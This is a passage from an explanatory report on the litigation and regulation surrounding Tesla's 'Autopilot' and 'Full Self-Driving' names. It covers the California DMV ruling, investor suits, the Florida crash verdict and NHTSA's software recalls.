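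The two legal versions of this argument are estoppel and laches. Estoppel stops a party from contradicting its earlier conduct when someone else reasonably relied on it. Laches bars a claim if the party bringing it waited unreasonably long and the delay harmed the other side. Both are hard to use against a government agency in California, where courts are reluctant to let an official's inaction deprive the public of a law's protection.

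Tesla's best evidence was a draft regulation from 2016. The DMV had proposed that using terms such as "self-driving", "automated" and "auto-pilot" would count as advertising a car as autonomous if the terms were likely to make a reasonably prudent person believe the car was autonomous. The final regulation left out the list of terms. Tesla took the omission to mean that nothing prohibited the words.

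The draft supports the DMV's case too. Tesla also claimed that the department had never indicated any problem with the names before July 2022. But if Tesla had followed the drafting closely enough to cite it, it would have known that officials had singled out terms almost identical to its two product names as likely to mislead. The general ban on misleading advertising also remained in force after the list of suspect words was dropped from one regulation.

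The DMV's 2015 letter to Tesla is more awkward for the state. In it, the DMV warned Tesla about its referral programme and mentioned both licences. It could have sent a similar warning about "Autopilot", which had already been on the market for a year.

The oldest advertisement on the DMV's list was 14 months old when the department filed its accusation, so the state was not trying to punish Tesla for what it had published in 2016. Tesla's argument about the delay did not prevent a ruling against the company in 2025, and Tesla has repeated the argument in court.

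### Free speech and the right to a jury

Tesla made two arguments under the First Amendment and the equivalent clause of California's constitution. It argued that the state was restricting truthful statements about Tesla's cars. It also argued that SB 1398 itself was invalid because a substantial number of its applications would suppress speech that was truthful and not misleading. If the second argument were right, the law would be invalid even if Tesla's feature names had deceived people.

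The first argument works only if the names were not misleading, because the US Supreme Court has held since 1980 that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. The judge therefore in effect rejected it when she found that the names were misleading.

Neither the judge nor the DMV could have accepted Tesla's argument that the statute was unconstitutional. California's constitution bars a state agency from refusing to enforce a statute on that ground unless an appeals court has already ruled the statute unconstitutional. Tesla still had a reason to raise the argument, because a company that doesn't make an argument before an agency can lose the right to make it in court later. The DMV replied in March 2024 that Tesla could not use the constitution to block the case (Brice, 2024, *Tesla's free-speech defense challenged by California DMV in false-advertising case*).

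Tesla also objected to having an administrative judge decide the case without a jury. It cited the jury clause in California's constitution and the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees juries in federal civil cases but has not been extended to the states by the Supreme Court.

### "Capability" as a promise about the future

In June 2024 Tesla asked the administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. At a hearing on 7 June its lawyers argued that nobody could be misled, given how often Tesla told customers to supervise the features. They also argued that "Full Self-Driving Capability" meant that a car would be able to drive itself after future software updates, not that it already could.

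Cox refused three days later. She held that the accusations, if true, would support action against Tesla, according to TimesLIVE (2024). She wrote that Tesla had not shown that the DMV "necessarily will be unable to present any relevant evidence", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

Tesla's argument about "capability" was risky. If the name meant that the car would drive itself after a software update, as Tesla told the DMV's judge, then it repeated the Hardware Statement, the claim at the centre of the buyers' lawsuit. By Musk's later admission, Tesla could not keep that promise for cars with Hardware 3.

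### The hearing of July 2025

Cox heard evidence in Oakland from 21 to 25 July 2025. The DMV called no customers as witnesses. Tesla later complained that the department had "relied almost entirely on the testimony of a single law professor", according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*.

Cox also had the advertisements themselves and surveys of how people understood them. A survey by a polling expert hired by Tesla found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names about what the systems could do, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. "Partly confused" may include people who misunderstood some minor function. But this is still a poor result for Tesla from its own expert, because California's courts ask whether a significant share of reasonable consumers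 could be misled, and do not require a majority.

Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the investigation had also found a difference between what Tesla told customers and what it told the state. Tesla's lawyers could not easily claim that the company had misunderstood its own product.

### Why one name was ambiguous and the other false

Cox sent her proposed decision to the DMV on 20 November 2025. It became public on 16 December, according to *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales* (Mui and Nieves, 2025). Cox found against Tesla on both names, but for different reasons.

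Tesla had long defended the name "Autopilot" by comparing it to an aircraft's autopilot, which does much of the work but still needs a pilot. Cox accepted that the word was not "unambiguously false". She still held that it "follows a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers while keeping some deniability about the intended meaning. A reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot does not need their constant, undivided attention. That belief is wrong because the driver remains responsible throughout.

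She was harsher about "Full Self-Driving Capability", which she called "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name to mean that the car could fully drive itself. It had also argued that the name described a real capability still to come. The two arguments fit badly together, since a customer would have to dismiss the name as sales talk and also read it as a forecast.

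Cox rejected Tesla's argument that its statements were forecasts. Tesla had written that the system "is designed" to make trips with no action from the driver, and she read the present tense as describing the product as it stood. She also pointed to Tesla's suggestion that only "legal reasons" kept a person in the driver's seat. Her reasoning about tense is strong for the "is designed" sentence but weaker for the passage about the journey from home, where Tesla wrote that the owner "will need" only to get in and that the car "will figure out" the route.

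Tesla's disclaimers were a better defence of the name "Autopilot" than of "Full Self-Driving Capability". "Autopilot" is ambiguous, and a warning to stay alert can clarify it, just as a passenger who knows that aircraft have pilots is not misled by the word. The same warning cannot clarify "full self-driving" because it contradicts it. The finding on "Autopilot" also depends more on evidence of what people actually thought, which makes it the easier of the two to attack on appeal.

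### From two suspensions to none

Cox proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian", but she saw no reason to expect the company to stop without such a threat. Tesla had already changed its wording several times, and she did not think changing it again would be a burden.

The judge refused to order restitution because the case had not established any financial loss that she could measure, and working out what each customer was owed would have been impractical. The DMV had won without calling customers as witnesses, but it had no evidence for calculating refunds.

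The DMV adopted her findings and reduced the penalty, as it explained in California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

| Licence | Cox's proposal | DMV's decision, 16 December 2025 | Result, 17 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 30-day suspension | Suspension permanently stayed, so it would not take effect | No suspension |
| Dealer | 30-day suspension | Suspension only if Tesla failed to deal with "Autopilot" within 60 days | No suspension |

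The manufacturing suspension was a larger threat to Tesla than the sales suspension. Electrek puts the output of Tesla's Fremont factory at around half a million cars a year, while Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* reports more than 135,000 new Tesla registrations in California in the first nine months of 2025.

sales in California: 135,000 ÷ 9 = 15,000 cars a month

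production in Fremont: 500,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 42,000 cars a month

Closing the factory for a month would have lost Tesla nearly three times as many cars as stopping its California sales. It would also have affected customers in other states, who had nothing to do with the case, and around 20,000 workers. A sales ban targeted the advertising more directly, though some of the 15,000 customers would presumably have waited a month and then bought the car.

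Transport Topics and CBT News gave the deadline as 90 days, but the DMV gave it as 60 in its announcement. The 60 days ended on 14 February 2026. Steve Gordon, the DMV's director, told reporters that the department was asking Tesla "to properly brand these vehicles", as the company had done in other markets. According to the Daily Dot, some of Musk's supporters blamed the governor, Gavin Newsom, whose press office replied that the DMV had decided independently.

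Tesla said publicly that the order was only about the word "Autopilot" and that "not one single customer came forward" to complain. It added that sales in California would continue uninterrupted, and they did. The company stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and on 17 February the California DMV announced that it would not suspend either licence (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

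The 60-day ultimatum covered only the name that Cox had found ambiguous. Tesla did not have to do anything more about "Full Self-Driving", which she had found false, because the DMV considered that adding "(Supervised)" had already made the need for a driver clear. That is hard to reconcile with the department's 2022 argument that a disclaimer contradicting the label did not cure the violation. The DMV could answer that every customer sees a word in the name but not a sentence further down a web page. Even so, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" still contradicts itself, and the department accepted it without a ruling on whether the new name would satisfy SB 1398.

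### Tesla's suit against the DMV

On 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV cleared it, Tesla sued the department in the Superior Court of California. The case number is 26STCP00629, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Tesla called the decision "factually wrong" and "legally flawed", and said the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. Tesla wants the court to reverse the order and restore its right to use "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability".

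California generally gives a licence holder about 60 days to ask a court to review a decision like the DMV's, so Tesla could not safely put off suing until it heard whether the agency was satisfied. Complying removed the risk of a sales ban while the court considered the case. Electrek found it contradictory for Tesla to comply and then sue, but the deadline is a simpler explanation for the timing.

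Tesla's most prominent complaint is that the DMV called no consumer witnesses and never proved that any Californian was actually confused. The legal test, however, is whether an advertisement would probably mislead a reasonable consumer, and a judge can decide that from the words and from surveys. Testimony from a dozen customers would not have shown what buyers in general believed. Tesla's objection to the law professor has more force, especially on "Autopilot", because an expert in law has no special knowledge of how car buyers understand a word. But judges usually review such decisions on the evidence from the original hearing, so the court will also have the survey from Tesla's own expert.

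Tesla's other main argument is that it was "impossible to buy a Tesla" with either feature without seeing clear and repeated statements that the features did not make the car autonomous. In the class action, where Claims Journal reported its victory in October 2026, Tesla successfully argued almost the reverse about the Hardware Statement, that nobody could assume buyers had seen it, and buyers could not prove as a group that they had. The two positions are compatible if the warnings appeared where every customer had to look and the hardware claim did not.

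Winning could help Tesla in other lawsuits as well as let it use the two old names again. California courts can treat a question that an agency has decided after a full hearing as settled when the same party faces it in another case, but normally only once the decision is final. Cox's findings would be useful to the buyers who sued in June 2026 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", but while Tesla's challenge is pending, they will find it harder to argue that those findings bind the company. If Tesla won the right to bring the names back, it would still have to comply with SB 1398 unless the court also struck down that law.

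The suit was still pending in late February 2026, when KFI AM 640 gave the last report of its status, and the court had not announced a hearing date.

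## Attorneys general, prosecutors, investors and crash victims

Like the California DMV, state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department could have challenged what Tesla said about self-driving, and some could have sought heavier penalties. By December 2026 none of these other authorities was known to have brought a case. Investors sued and lost. A Florida jury made the largest award, in a suit over a fatal crash. Tesla's advertising was only part of the evidence in that case.

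These cases differ in what the accuser has to prove about Tesla's state of mind, about whether anyone relied on its statements, and about the damage done.

| Who brings the case | Intent | Reliance | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general, under California's consumer laws | None; for false advertising, Tesla should have known the claim was misleading | None | None, for penalties or an order to stop |
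| FTC, for deceptive advertising | None | None | None, but the claim must be likely to affect what people buy |
| Federal prosecutors, for wire fraud | Intent to defraud, beyond reasonable doubt | None by any particular victim | A scheme to obtain money or property, even if it failed |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Intent or extreme recklessness under its main anti-fraud rule; carelessness under some others | None | None |
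| Investors | Facts that strongly suggest intent or deliberate recklessness | Presumed, if the share price reflected the statement | A loss when the truth came out |
| Crash victims, for a defective design in Florida | None for compensation; gross negligence or intentional misconduct for punitive damages | None | Death or injury that the defect helped cause |

### State attorneys general

In July 2023 CNBC reported that the office of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was asking about the safety and marketing of Tesla's driver assistance. According to The Washington Times (2023), the office had contacted Greg Wester, a Model 3 owner who had complained to the FTC about phantom braking, and a former employee who had criticised the technology. MobileSyrup (2023) reported that it had contacted several customers and former employees. A customer gave CNBC a voicemail from the office, but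 CNBC could not get the office to confirm an investigation, as SlashGear's *Tesla Faces New Investigation In California Over Autopilot Complaints* noted.

No public case followed. The calls show someone in the office was collecting information. The one complaint reporters described in detail was about braking, which is more a safety problem than an advertising one.

Bonta, California's attorney general, could have brought a case that the buyers could not, because a state suing under its own consumer laws does not need a certified class and Tesla's arbitration agreement does not bind it. He can seek repayment to customers and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. The time limit under the Unfair Competition Law is four years. Tesla kept the Hardware Statement on its website until August 2024, so the state could still sue over the statement's last months on the site until the summer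 of 2028.

No other state attorney general is known to have sued Tesla over these claims either. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia sided with Tesla, asking an appeals court to overturn the Florida crash verdict.

### The request to the Federal Trade Commission

In August 2021 two Democratic senators, Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey, asked the FTC, which polices deceptive advertising, to investigate how Tesla advertised Autopilot and FSD. They argued that Tesla had overstated what its cars could do and that drivers who believed the claims were in danger. Two consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, had made similar requests in 2018 and 2019.

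The FTC has brought no public case in response. It could have sought an order against the advertising without proving that Tesla meant to deceive anyone. Refunds for buyers would have been harder to win, because four months before the senators wrote, the Supreme Court had ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual route to federal court to get them. The FTC would normally have had to win a case before its own administrative judge first and then prove in court that Tesla's conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

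The public's complaints to the FTC may have had more effect than the senators' letter. The Hill's *California AG investigating Tesla over autopilot safety, marketing* reported that the California attorney general's office contacted Wester the year after his complaint. The FTC shares complaints with state authorities, which is probably how the office found him.

### What Tesla has disclosed about the prosecutors

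Most of what the public knows about the Justice Department's inquiry comes from Tesla's reports to its shareholders. At the end of January 2023, Tesla disclosed that the department had asked for "documents related to Tesla’s Autopilot and FSD features" (IndustryWeek, *US Justice Dept. Investigating Tesla Self-Driving Features*, 2023). That October it mentioned subpoenas for the first time, according to Fortune (2023). RTTNews' *Tesla Reveals DOJ Subpoenas On EV Range, Features, Personal Benefits* reported that the department also wanted material on the range of Tesla's cars, personal benefits, related parties and personnel decisions.

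Tesla later became less specific. In its report for the third quarter of 2024, Tesla (2024) wrote that it regularly received requests, including subpoenas, from agencies including the Justice Department and the SEC. It listed "Autopilot and FSD Capability" among the topics but no longer said which agency had asked about which topic. Tesla (2026) used nearly the same words in its report for the first quarter of 2026 and added Robotaxi, its ride-hailing service, to the topics.

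The vaguer wording in the 2026 report doesn't show whether prosecutors are still interested in FSD. Transport Topics' *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* still described federal prosecutors and the SEC as investigating misleading claims around the time Tesla was using that wording. Neither the prosecutors nor the SEC had announced charges over the self-driving claims by December 2026.

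Tesla also states in these reports that "no government agency in any ongoing investigation has concluded that any wrongdoing occurred". By the time Tesla repeated this in 2026, the California DMV had finished its investigation and ruled that the company's advertising broke state law. The statement does not cover that ruling because it refers only to ongoing investigations.

The SEC's inquiry is the more obscure of the two. Wccftech, a technology news site, says it concerns Musk's promotion of self-driving and dates it to January 2023, though that may only be when the press learned of it. The SEC protects investors, so it is examining whether Tesla or Musk misled people who bought shares. It can bring a case without finding a shareholder who lost money.

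Intent would be the hardest element for prosecutors to prove. The usual charge for false advertising on a national scale is wire fraud, which requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that somebody knowingly used false statements to get money. Repeatedly missing deadlines is not wire fraud if the person sincerely expected to meet them. Prosecutors would need evidence that the claims were knowingly false, such as an internal warning that reached Musk before he repeated one, and no such document is public.

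### The investors' case

Shareholders faced the same problem without a prosecutor's power to demand documents. Thomas Lamontagne filed *Lamontagne v. Tesla* in the federal court in San Francisco on 27 February 2023, on behalf of people who had bought Tesla stock over the previous four years. Two retirement funds for public employees in Oakland County, Michigan, later led the case. They said Tesla and Musk had misrepresented the safety, capability and development of the self-driving technology, and that the shares fell when the truth emerged.

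Investors can establish reliance more easily than car buyers. LoSavio's class failed because he could not show that every member had seen the Hardware Statement. In a securities case, the court can presume that a heavily traded share's price reflects what the company tells the public, and that anyone who bought at that price therefore relied on the company's statements indirectly, even if they had never heard of the Autopilot page.

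The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 makes other parts of the case harder. The complaint must set out specific facts that create a strong inference of intent or deliberate recklessness, and the plaintiffs normally can't demand internal documents until a judge has found the complaint sufficient. Under the act's safe harbour for forecasts, a company is not liable for a prediction that it identifies as one and accompanies with meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, the plaintiffs must show that the speaker actually knew the prediction was false. Congress wanted companies to be able to discuss their plans without paying damages each time one failed. Tesla had already benefited from the act in January 2021, when the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of a suit over delays in producing the Model 3 (Shearman & Sterling, *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of A Putative Securities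 Class Action*).

Many of the statements in *Lamontagne* were forecasts too, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case on 30 September 2024. The investors had pointed out that Musk was closely involved in the engineering and had made nearly $34 billion in profit selling Tesla shares during the period. The judge held that his "hands-on" management did not mean he knew more than he had disclosed, according to Insurance Journal (2024), and that the sales did not show him cashing out at other shareholders' expense. She allowed the investors to amend their complaint, but they appealed.

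The investors lost again on 2 December 2025. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), an unpublished memorandum, the Ninth Circuit sorted Musk's and Tesla's statements into three groups and found that the investors had not adequately alleged falsity in any of them.

Because Tesla had said the system required "a fully attentive driver", the judges read Musk's safety claims as comparing drivers who used the technology with drivers who did not. Similar warnings had not helped Tesla much in the DMV proceedings. The investors had also cited Musk's remark that the software was "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges found that he had not told anyone the car was already autonomous, because he had also said he still had to intervene.

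The third group covered eight statements about when full autonomy would arrive. The judges classed at least four as opinions. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, a speaker can be liable for an opinion he does not honestly hold, or for leaving out facts that make it misleading. The investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved his own timetable. Their best evidence was Tesla's letters to the California DMV in late 2020 and March 2021, which were more cautious than Musk had been in public. But those letters came after some of his statements and concerned only the software for city streets. Tesla also explained in them that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", which suggests excessive optimism more than a lie.

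The appeal judges also found no strong sign of intent. They noted that Musk sold his shares after the bad news came out, and that he needed cash to buy Twitter. Because the case failed on both falsity and intent, they did not decide whether Tesla's 2018 settlement with the SEC disqualified it from the safe harbour. In January 2026 the panel refused to reconsider the case, Mealey's reported in *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

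The ruling did not deal with the Hardware Statement, because none of the three groups was about whether the cars already had adequate equipment.

A second investor suit concerns later statements. Denise Morand filed it in Texas on 4 August 2025 on behalf of people who bought shares between April 2023 and 22 June 2025. According to CFO Dive, it accuses Tesla, Musk and two finance chiefs of concealing the technology's risks. In April 2026, Tesla asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in California (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*). Texas is in a different federal circuit, so the judge may find the California rulings persuasive but does not have to follow them. No decision had been reported at last check.

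### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, in a Model S with Autopilot on. During a call to an airline, he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour, where the limit was 45, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

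Earlier suits over Autopilot deaths had mostly involved the Tesla's own driver, whom the company could blame. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver in the first such trial had been drinking, and Tesla won. Benavides and Angulo were only standing near a road. McGee settled separately with Benavides's family.

The victims mainly claimed that Autopilot's design was defective. They said Tesla let drivers use it on roads it could not handle, although Tesla's instructions restricted it to divided highways without cross traffic. They also said it did too little to keep drivers attentive. If a driver ignored enough warnings, the car switched Autopilot off, which Tesla called a "strikeout". The driver could get it back by shifting into park and then drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the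 day of the crash. An expert for the victims testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

Tesla blamed the crash on McGee alone. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed had he been watching the road. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car sold in 2019 could have stopped in those circumstances. That is a strong answer to the complaint that the car failed to brake, but it doesn't really address the evidence about strikeouts, because McGee might have been less willing to look away if the car had locked him out of Autopilot earlier in the drive.

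### How the jury came to hear about marketing

A design-defect case does not require proof of false advertising, but Florida's test for a defect made Tesla's marketing relevant in this case. Jurors may consider whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. A company's public statements affect what people expect of a car and how they are likely to use it.

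In her pretrial ruling, Judge Beth Bloom cited Musk's talk of "superhuman sensors", his prediction that human intervention would soon make driving less safe, and the 2016 film in which the driver is present "for legal reasons". Tesla objected that Musk's statements were about future cars and distracted the jury from what was possible in 2019. The Ninth Circuit gave similar statements considerable protection against investors' claims. That safe harbour did not apply in Miami because the victims were using the statements as evidence about a product, not suing over the statements themselves.

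On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set total compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Tesla's share of compensation: 33% × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

total against Tesla: $42.6 million + $200 million = $242.6 million

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* treats the punitive award as a penalty for how Tesla marketed Autopilot, which probably goes too far. According to Tesla's motion, Bloom had already ruled that the marketing was not relevant to punitive damages because it was unrelated to the victims' injuries. Tesla was describing Bloom's own ruling to her, so it is unlikely to have misstated it. Under that ruling, jurors could punish Tesla only for how it had developed Autopilot and responded to earlier crashes. They may still have been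 angry about the advertising, but the verdict doesn't show whether they were.

### The later rulings

Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had ruled in *Tesla v. Banner* that the family of a driver killed in a Tesla on Autopilot could not seek punitive damages, partly because the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom had distinguished that case before the trial, saying her own record contained more evidence of what Tesla knew about the dangers.

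The two sides also disagreed about which compensation counts toward Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is three times compensation. Using the full $129 million gives a limit of $387 million, well above the punitive award. Using only Tesla's share lowers the limit to about $128 million. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the parties had agreed on a cap before trial and interpreted it in these two ways. The table shows what Tesla would owe under each reduction it requested.

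| Result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share, on constitutional grounds | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
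| No punitive damages, and total compensation cut to $69 million | $22.8 million | $0 | $22.8 million |

Bloom rejected all these requests in February 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Electrek reports that she had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims did not exist.

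Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, on 16 March 2026. On 9 July the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting the company. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful inventions, and that Bloom should at least have applied the cap to Tesla's share. The same day, Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) called for the court to throw out the whole punitive award because the jury had held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending after filing its own brief. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March.

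Tesla can afford to pay the whole judgment, which is roughly equal to one day's sales. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $22.4 billion, or about $249 million a day. Other victims' claims could add to the cost, because their lawyers now know which evidence persuaded a jury.

### From Autopilot to FSD

McGee was using Autopilot in 2019, before Tesla had released any software for driving on city streets, so the Benavides jury did not judge FSD or have to decide whether the name "Full Self-Driving" was misleading.

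Only some of the reasoning would carry over to an FSD crash. The argument that Autopilot was available on the wrong kind of road would be much weaker, because Tesla designed FSD for ordinary streets. The argument about inattentive drivers applies to any Level 2 system, and perhaps more to a capable one, since a driver who rarely has to step in has more reason to stop watching. A jury would also have to assess the driver monitoring in the particular car, because Florida's standard for a design is what was possible when the car was built.

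A suit over a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2023 could have tested these questions, since it did involve FSD, but Tesla settled it in June 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). That September, Tesla settled another death case, this time over Autopilot (Carscoops, 2026, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*). A settlement can compensate a family quickly, but it leaves no finding that later victims can use.

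A crash verdict does not help an owner who only wants a refund. Product liability law generally covers injuries and damage to other property, so an owner whose only loss is the price of the product usually has to rely on contract and consumer law.

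## What the federal safety regulator could and did require

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, can get Tesla's software changed in every car that runs it, whereas a jury can make Tesla pay for a crash that has already happened. NHTSA can act only on safety grounds, and its recall power does not cover false advertising. Tesla's two largest recalls of its driver-assistance software, both in 2023, resulted from NHTSA investigations, and neither required Tesla to change a product name.

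### From complaint to recall

American car makers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, so Tesla does not need NHTSA's approval before it releases new driver-assistance software. The agency acts after the release. NHTSA's *Recalls* gives an unreasonable safety risk and failure to meet a minimum safety standard as the two grounds for recalling a car. The agency has relied on the first ground in its cases about Autopilot and FSD.

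NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation starts with complaints from owners and crash reports from companies. Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was running shortly before impact. Anyone can also petition for an investigation. If the reports suggest a pattern, the office opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the maker for crash data, test results and design records. In the next stage, an engineering analysis, investigators run their own tests and may compare the car with rival products. NHTSA must reach that stage before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

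A carmaker can recall its cars at any time, and most do so before NHTSA orders a recall. The carmaker files a defect report, writes to owners and provides a free remedy. NHTSA can later open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

The agency can also fine a company that does not answer its questions. In 2024 the maximum fine was $27,168 per violation per day, with a cap of about $136 million for a related series of violations. The cap is about half a day's revenue for Tesla, so the threat of a recall probably matters more.

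Drivers using a Level 2 system are supposed to correct the software's mistakes, so besides counting those mistakes, NHTSA has to examine whether the design keeps drivers attentive and gives them time to step in.

### The FSD Beta recall of February 2023

NHTSA found the first big problem with FSD while testing Tesla's software for an investigation that had begun with Autopilot. In a statement quoted by Michigan Public (2023), the agency said FSD Beta's city-street steering "led to an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety". On 25 January 2023, NHTSA told Tesla about four kinds of FSD Beta behaviour and asked for a recall. Tesla agreed on 7 February and filed the recall report on 15 February. The recall, number 23V-085, covered 362,758 cars that had FSD Beta or were about to get it.

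Tesla and NHTSA described the faults very differently. Tesla wrote in its filing that the software might infringe "local traffic laws or customs" in rare circumstances. One of these was "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at certain stop signs. In a description that InsideEVs reproduced, NHTSA said the car could enter the intersection without coming to a complete stop. The other three faults were driving through late yellow lights without due care, responding poorly to changes in the speed limit, and going straight from a turn-only lane.

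Tesla knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related, but of no injuries or deaths. It promised a free software update within weeks. The recall was Tesla's second over stopping. A year earlier, the company had recalled nearly 54,000 cars because FSD Beta let them roll slowly through stop signs.

Tesla said in the report that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis, but it told owners that it "has decided that a defect" existed. Federal rules prescribe that wording for recall letters, so it is weak evidence that Tesla had changed its mind. Carsales' *Tesla recalls 362,000 vehicles* (2023) reported that Musk objected to the word "recall" for a wireless update, calling it "anachronistic and just flat wrong". He had a point about the everyday meaning, since nobody had to take a car anywhere. But because the update was legally a recall, Tesla had to notify owners and NHTSA could check the repair.

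### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

The Autopilot investigation was older and much larger. It began on 13 August 2021, after Teslas with Autopilot on hit emergency vehicles stopped in or beside the road, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis in June 2022 and closed it on 25 April 2024.

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. They set aside 489 and sorted the other 467 into three groups, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road after losing grip, often on a wet surface. In the remaining 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the steering assistance while the cruise control stayed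 on. NHTSA linked the 467 crashes to 14 deaths.

Those figures leave out FSD. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks down all 956 crashes, and 75 of the excluded crashes involved FSD Beta, including one that was fatal.

The best evidence about attention came from 109 crashes of the first type, for which investigators could work out when an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

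| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds, in which a car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about 145 metres. In a larger set of 135 crashes, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

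NHTSA said these drivers had satisfied Tesla's own system for monitoring attention and still had not reacted to what was in front of them. That was its answer to the argument Tesla could make that inattentive drivers cause crashes in any car.

The agency also compared Tesla with other makers of Level 2 systems and called it "an industry outlier". Autopilot did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on, but its checks on the driver were weak. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering assistance off. Rival systems paused while the driver steered and resumed automatically, which made it easier for the driver to stay involved.

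NHTSA's comparison also covered the name. Other companies generally used words such as "assist", "sense" or "team". NHTSA wrote that "Autopilot" suggests "drivers not being in control" and may lead people to trust the automation too much. California's administrative judge reached a similar conclusion in November 2025, but under an advertising law. NHTSA could perhaps have argued that the name was part of the defect, since it thought the word encouraged misuse. It closed the investigation without testing that argument, because Tesla had already filed a recall that dealt with the controls.

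### The Autopilot recall and whether it worked

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 cars across every model it had built with Autopilot. The company conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was another software update, this time in five parts. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, describes the five parts and raises doubts about several.

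| Problem | Tesla's remedy | NHTSA's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that steering assistance has gone off | An optional setting that turns off steering assistance and cruise control together | Off by default on cars already sold; drivers could change it while moving |
| Drivers can use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | None specific to this part |
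| Drivers look away as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later altered its sensitivity and timing |
| Drivers stop paying attention | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera | None specific to this part |
| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y | None specific to this part |

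The suspension was the biggest change for drivers who kept ignoring warnings. It resembles the longer lockout that an expert in the Benavides trial said would have prevented the crash in that case.

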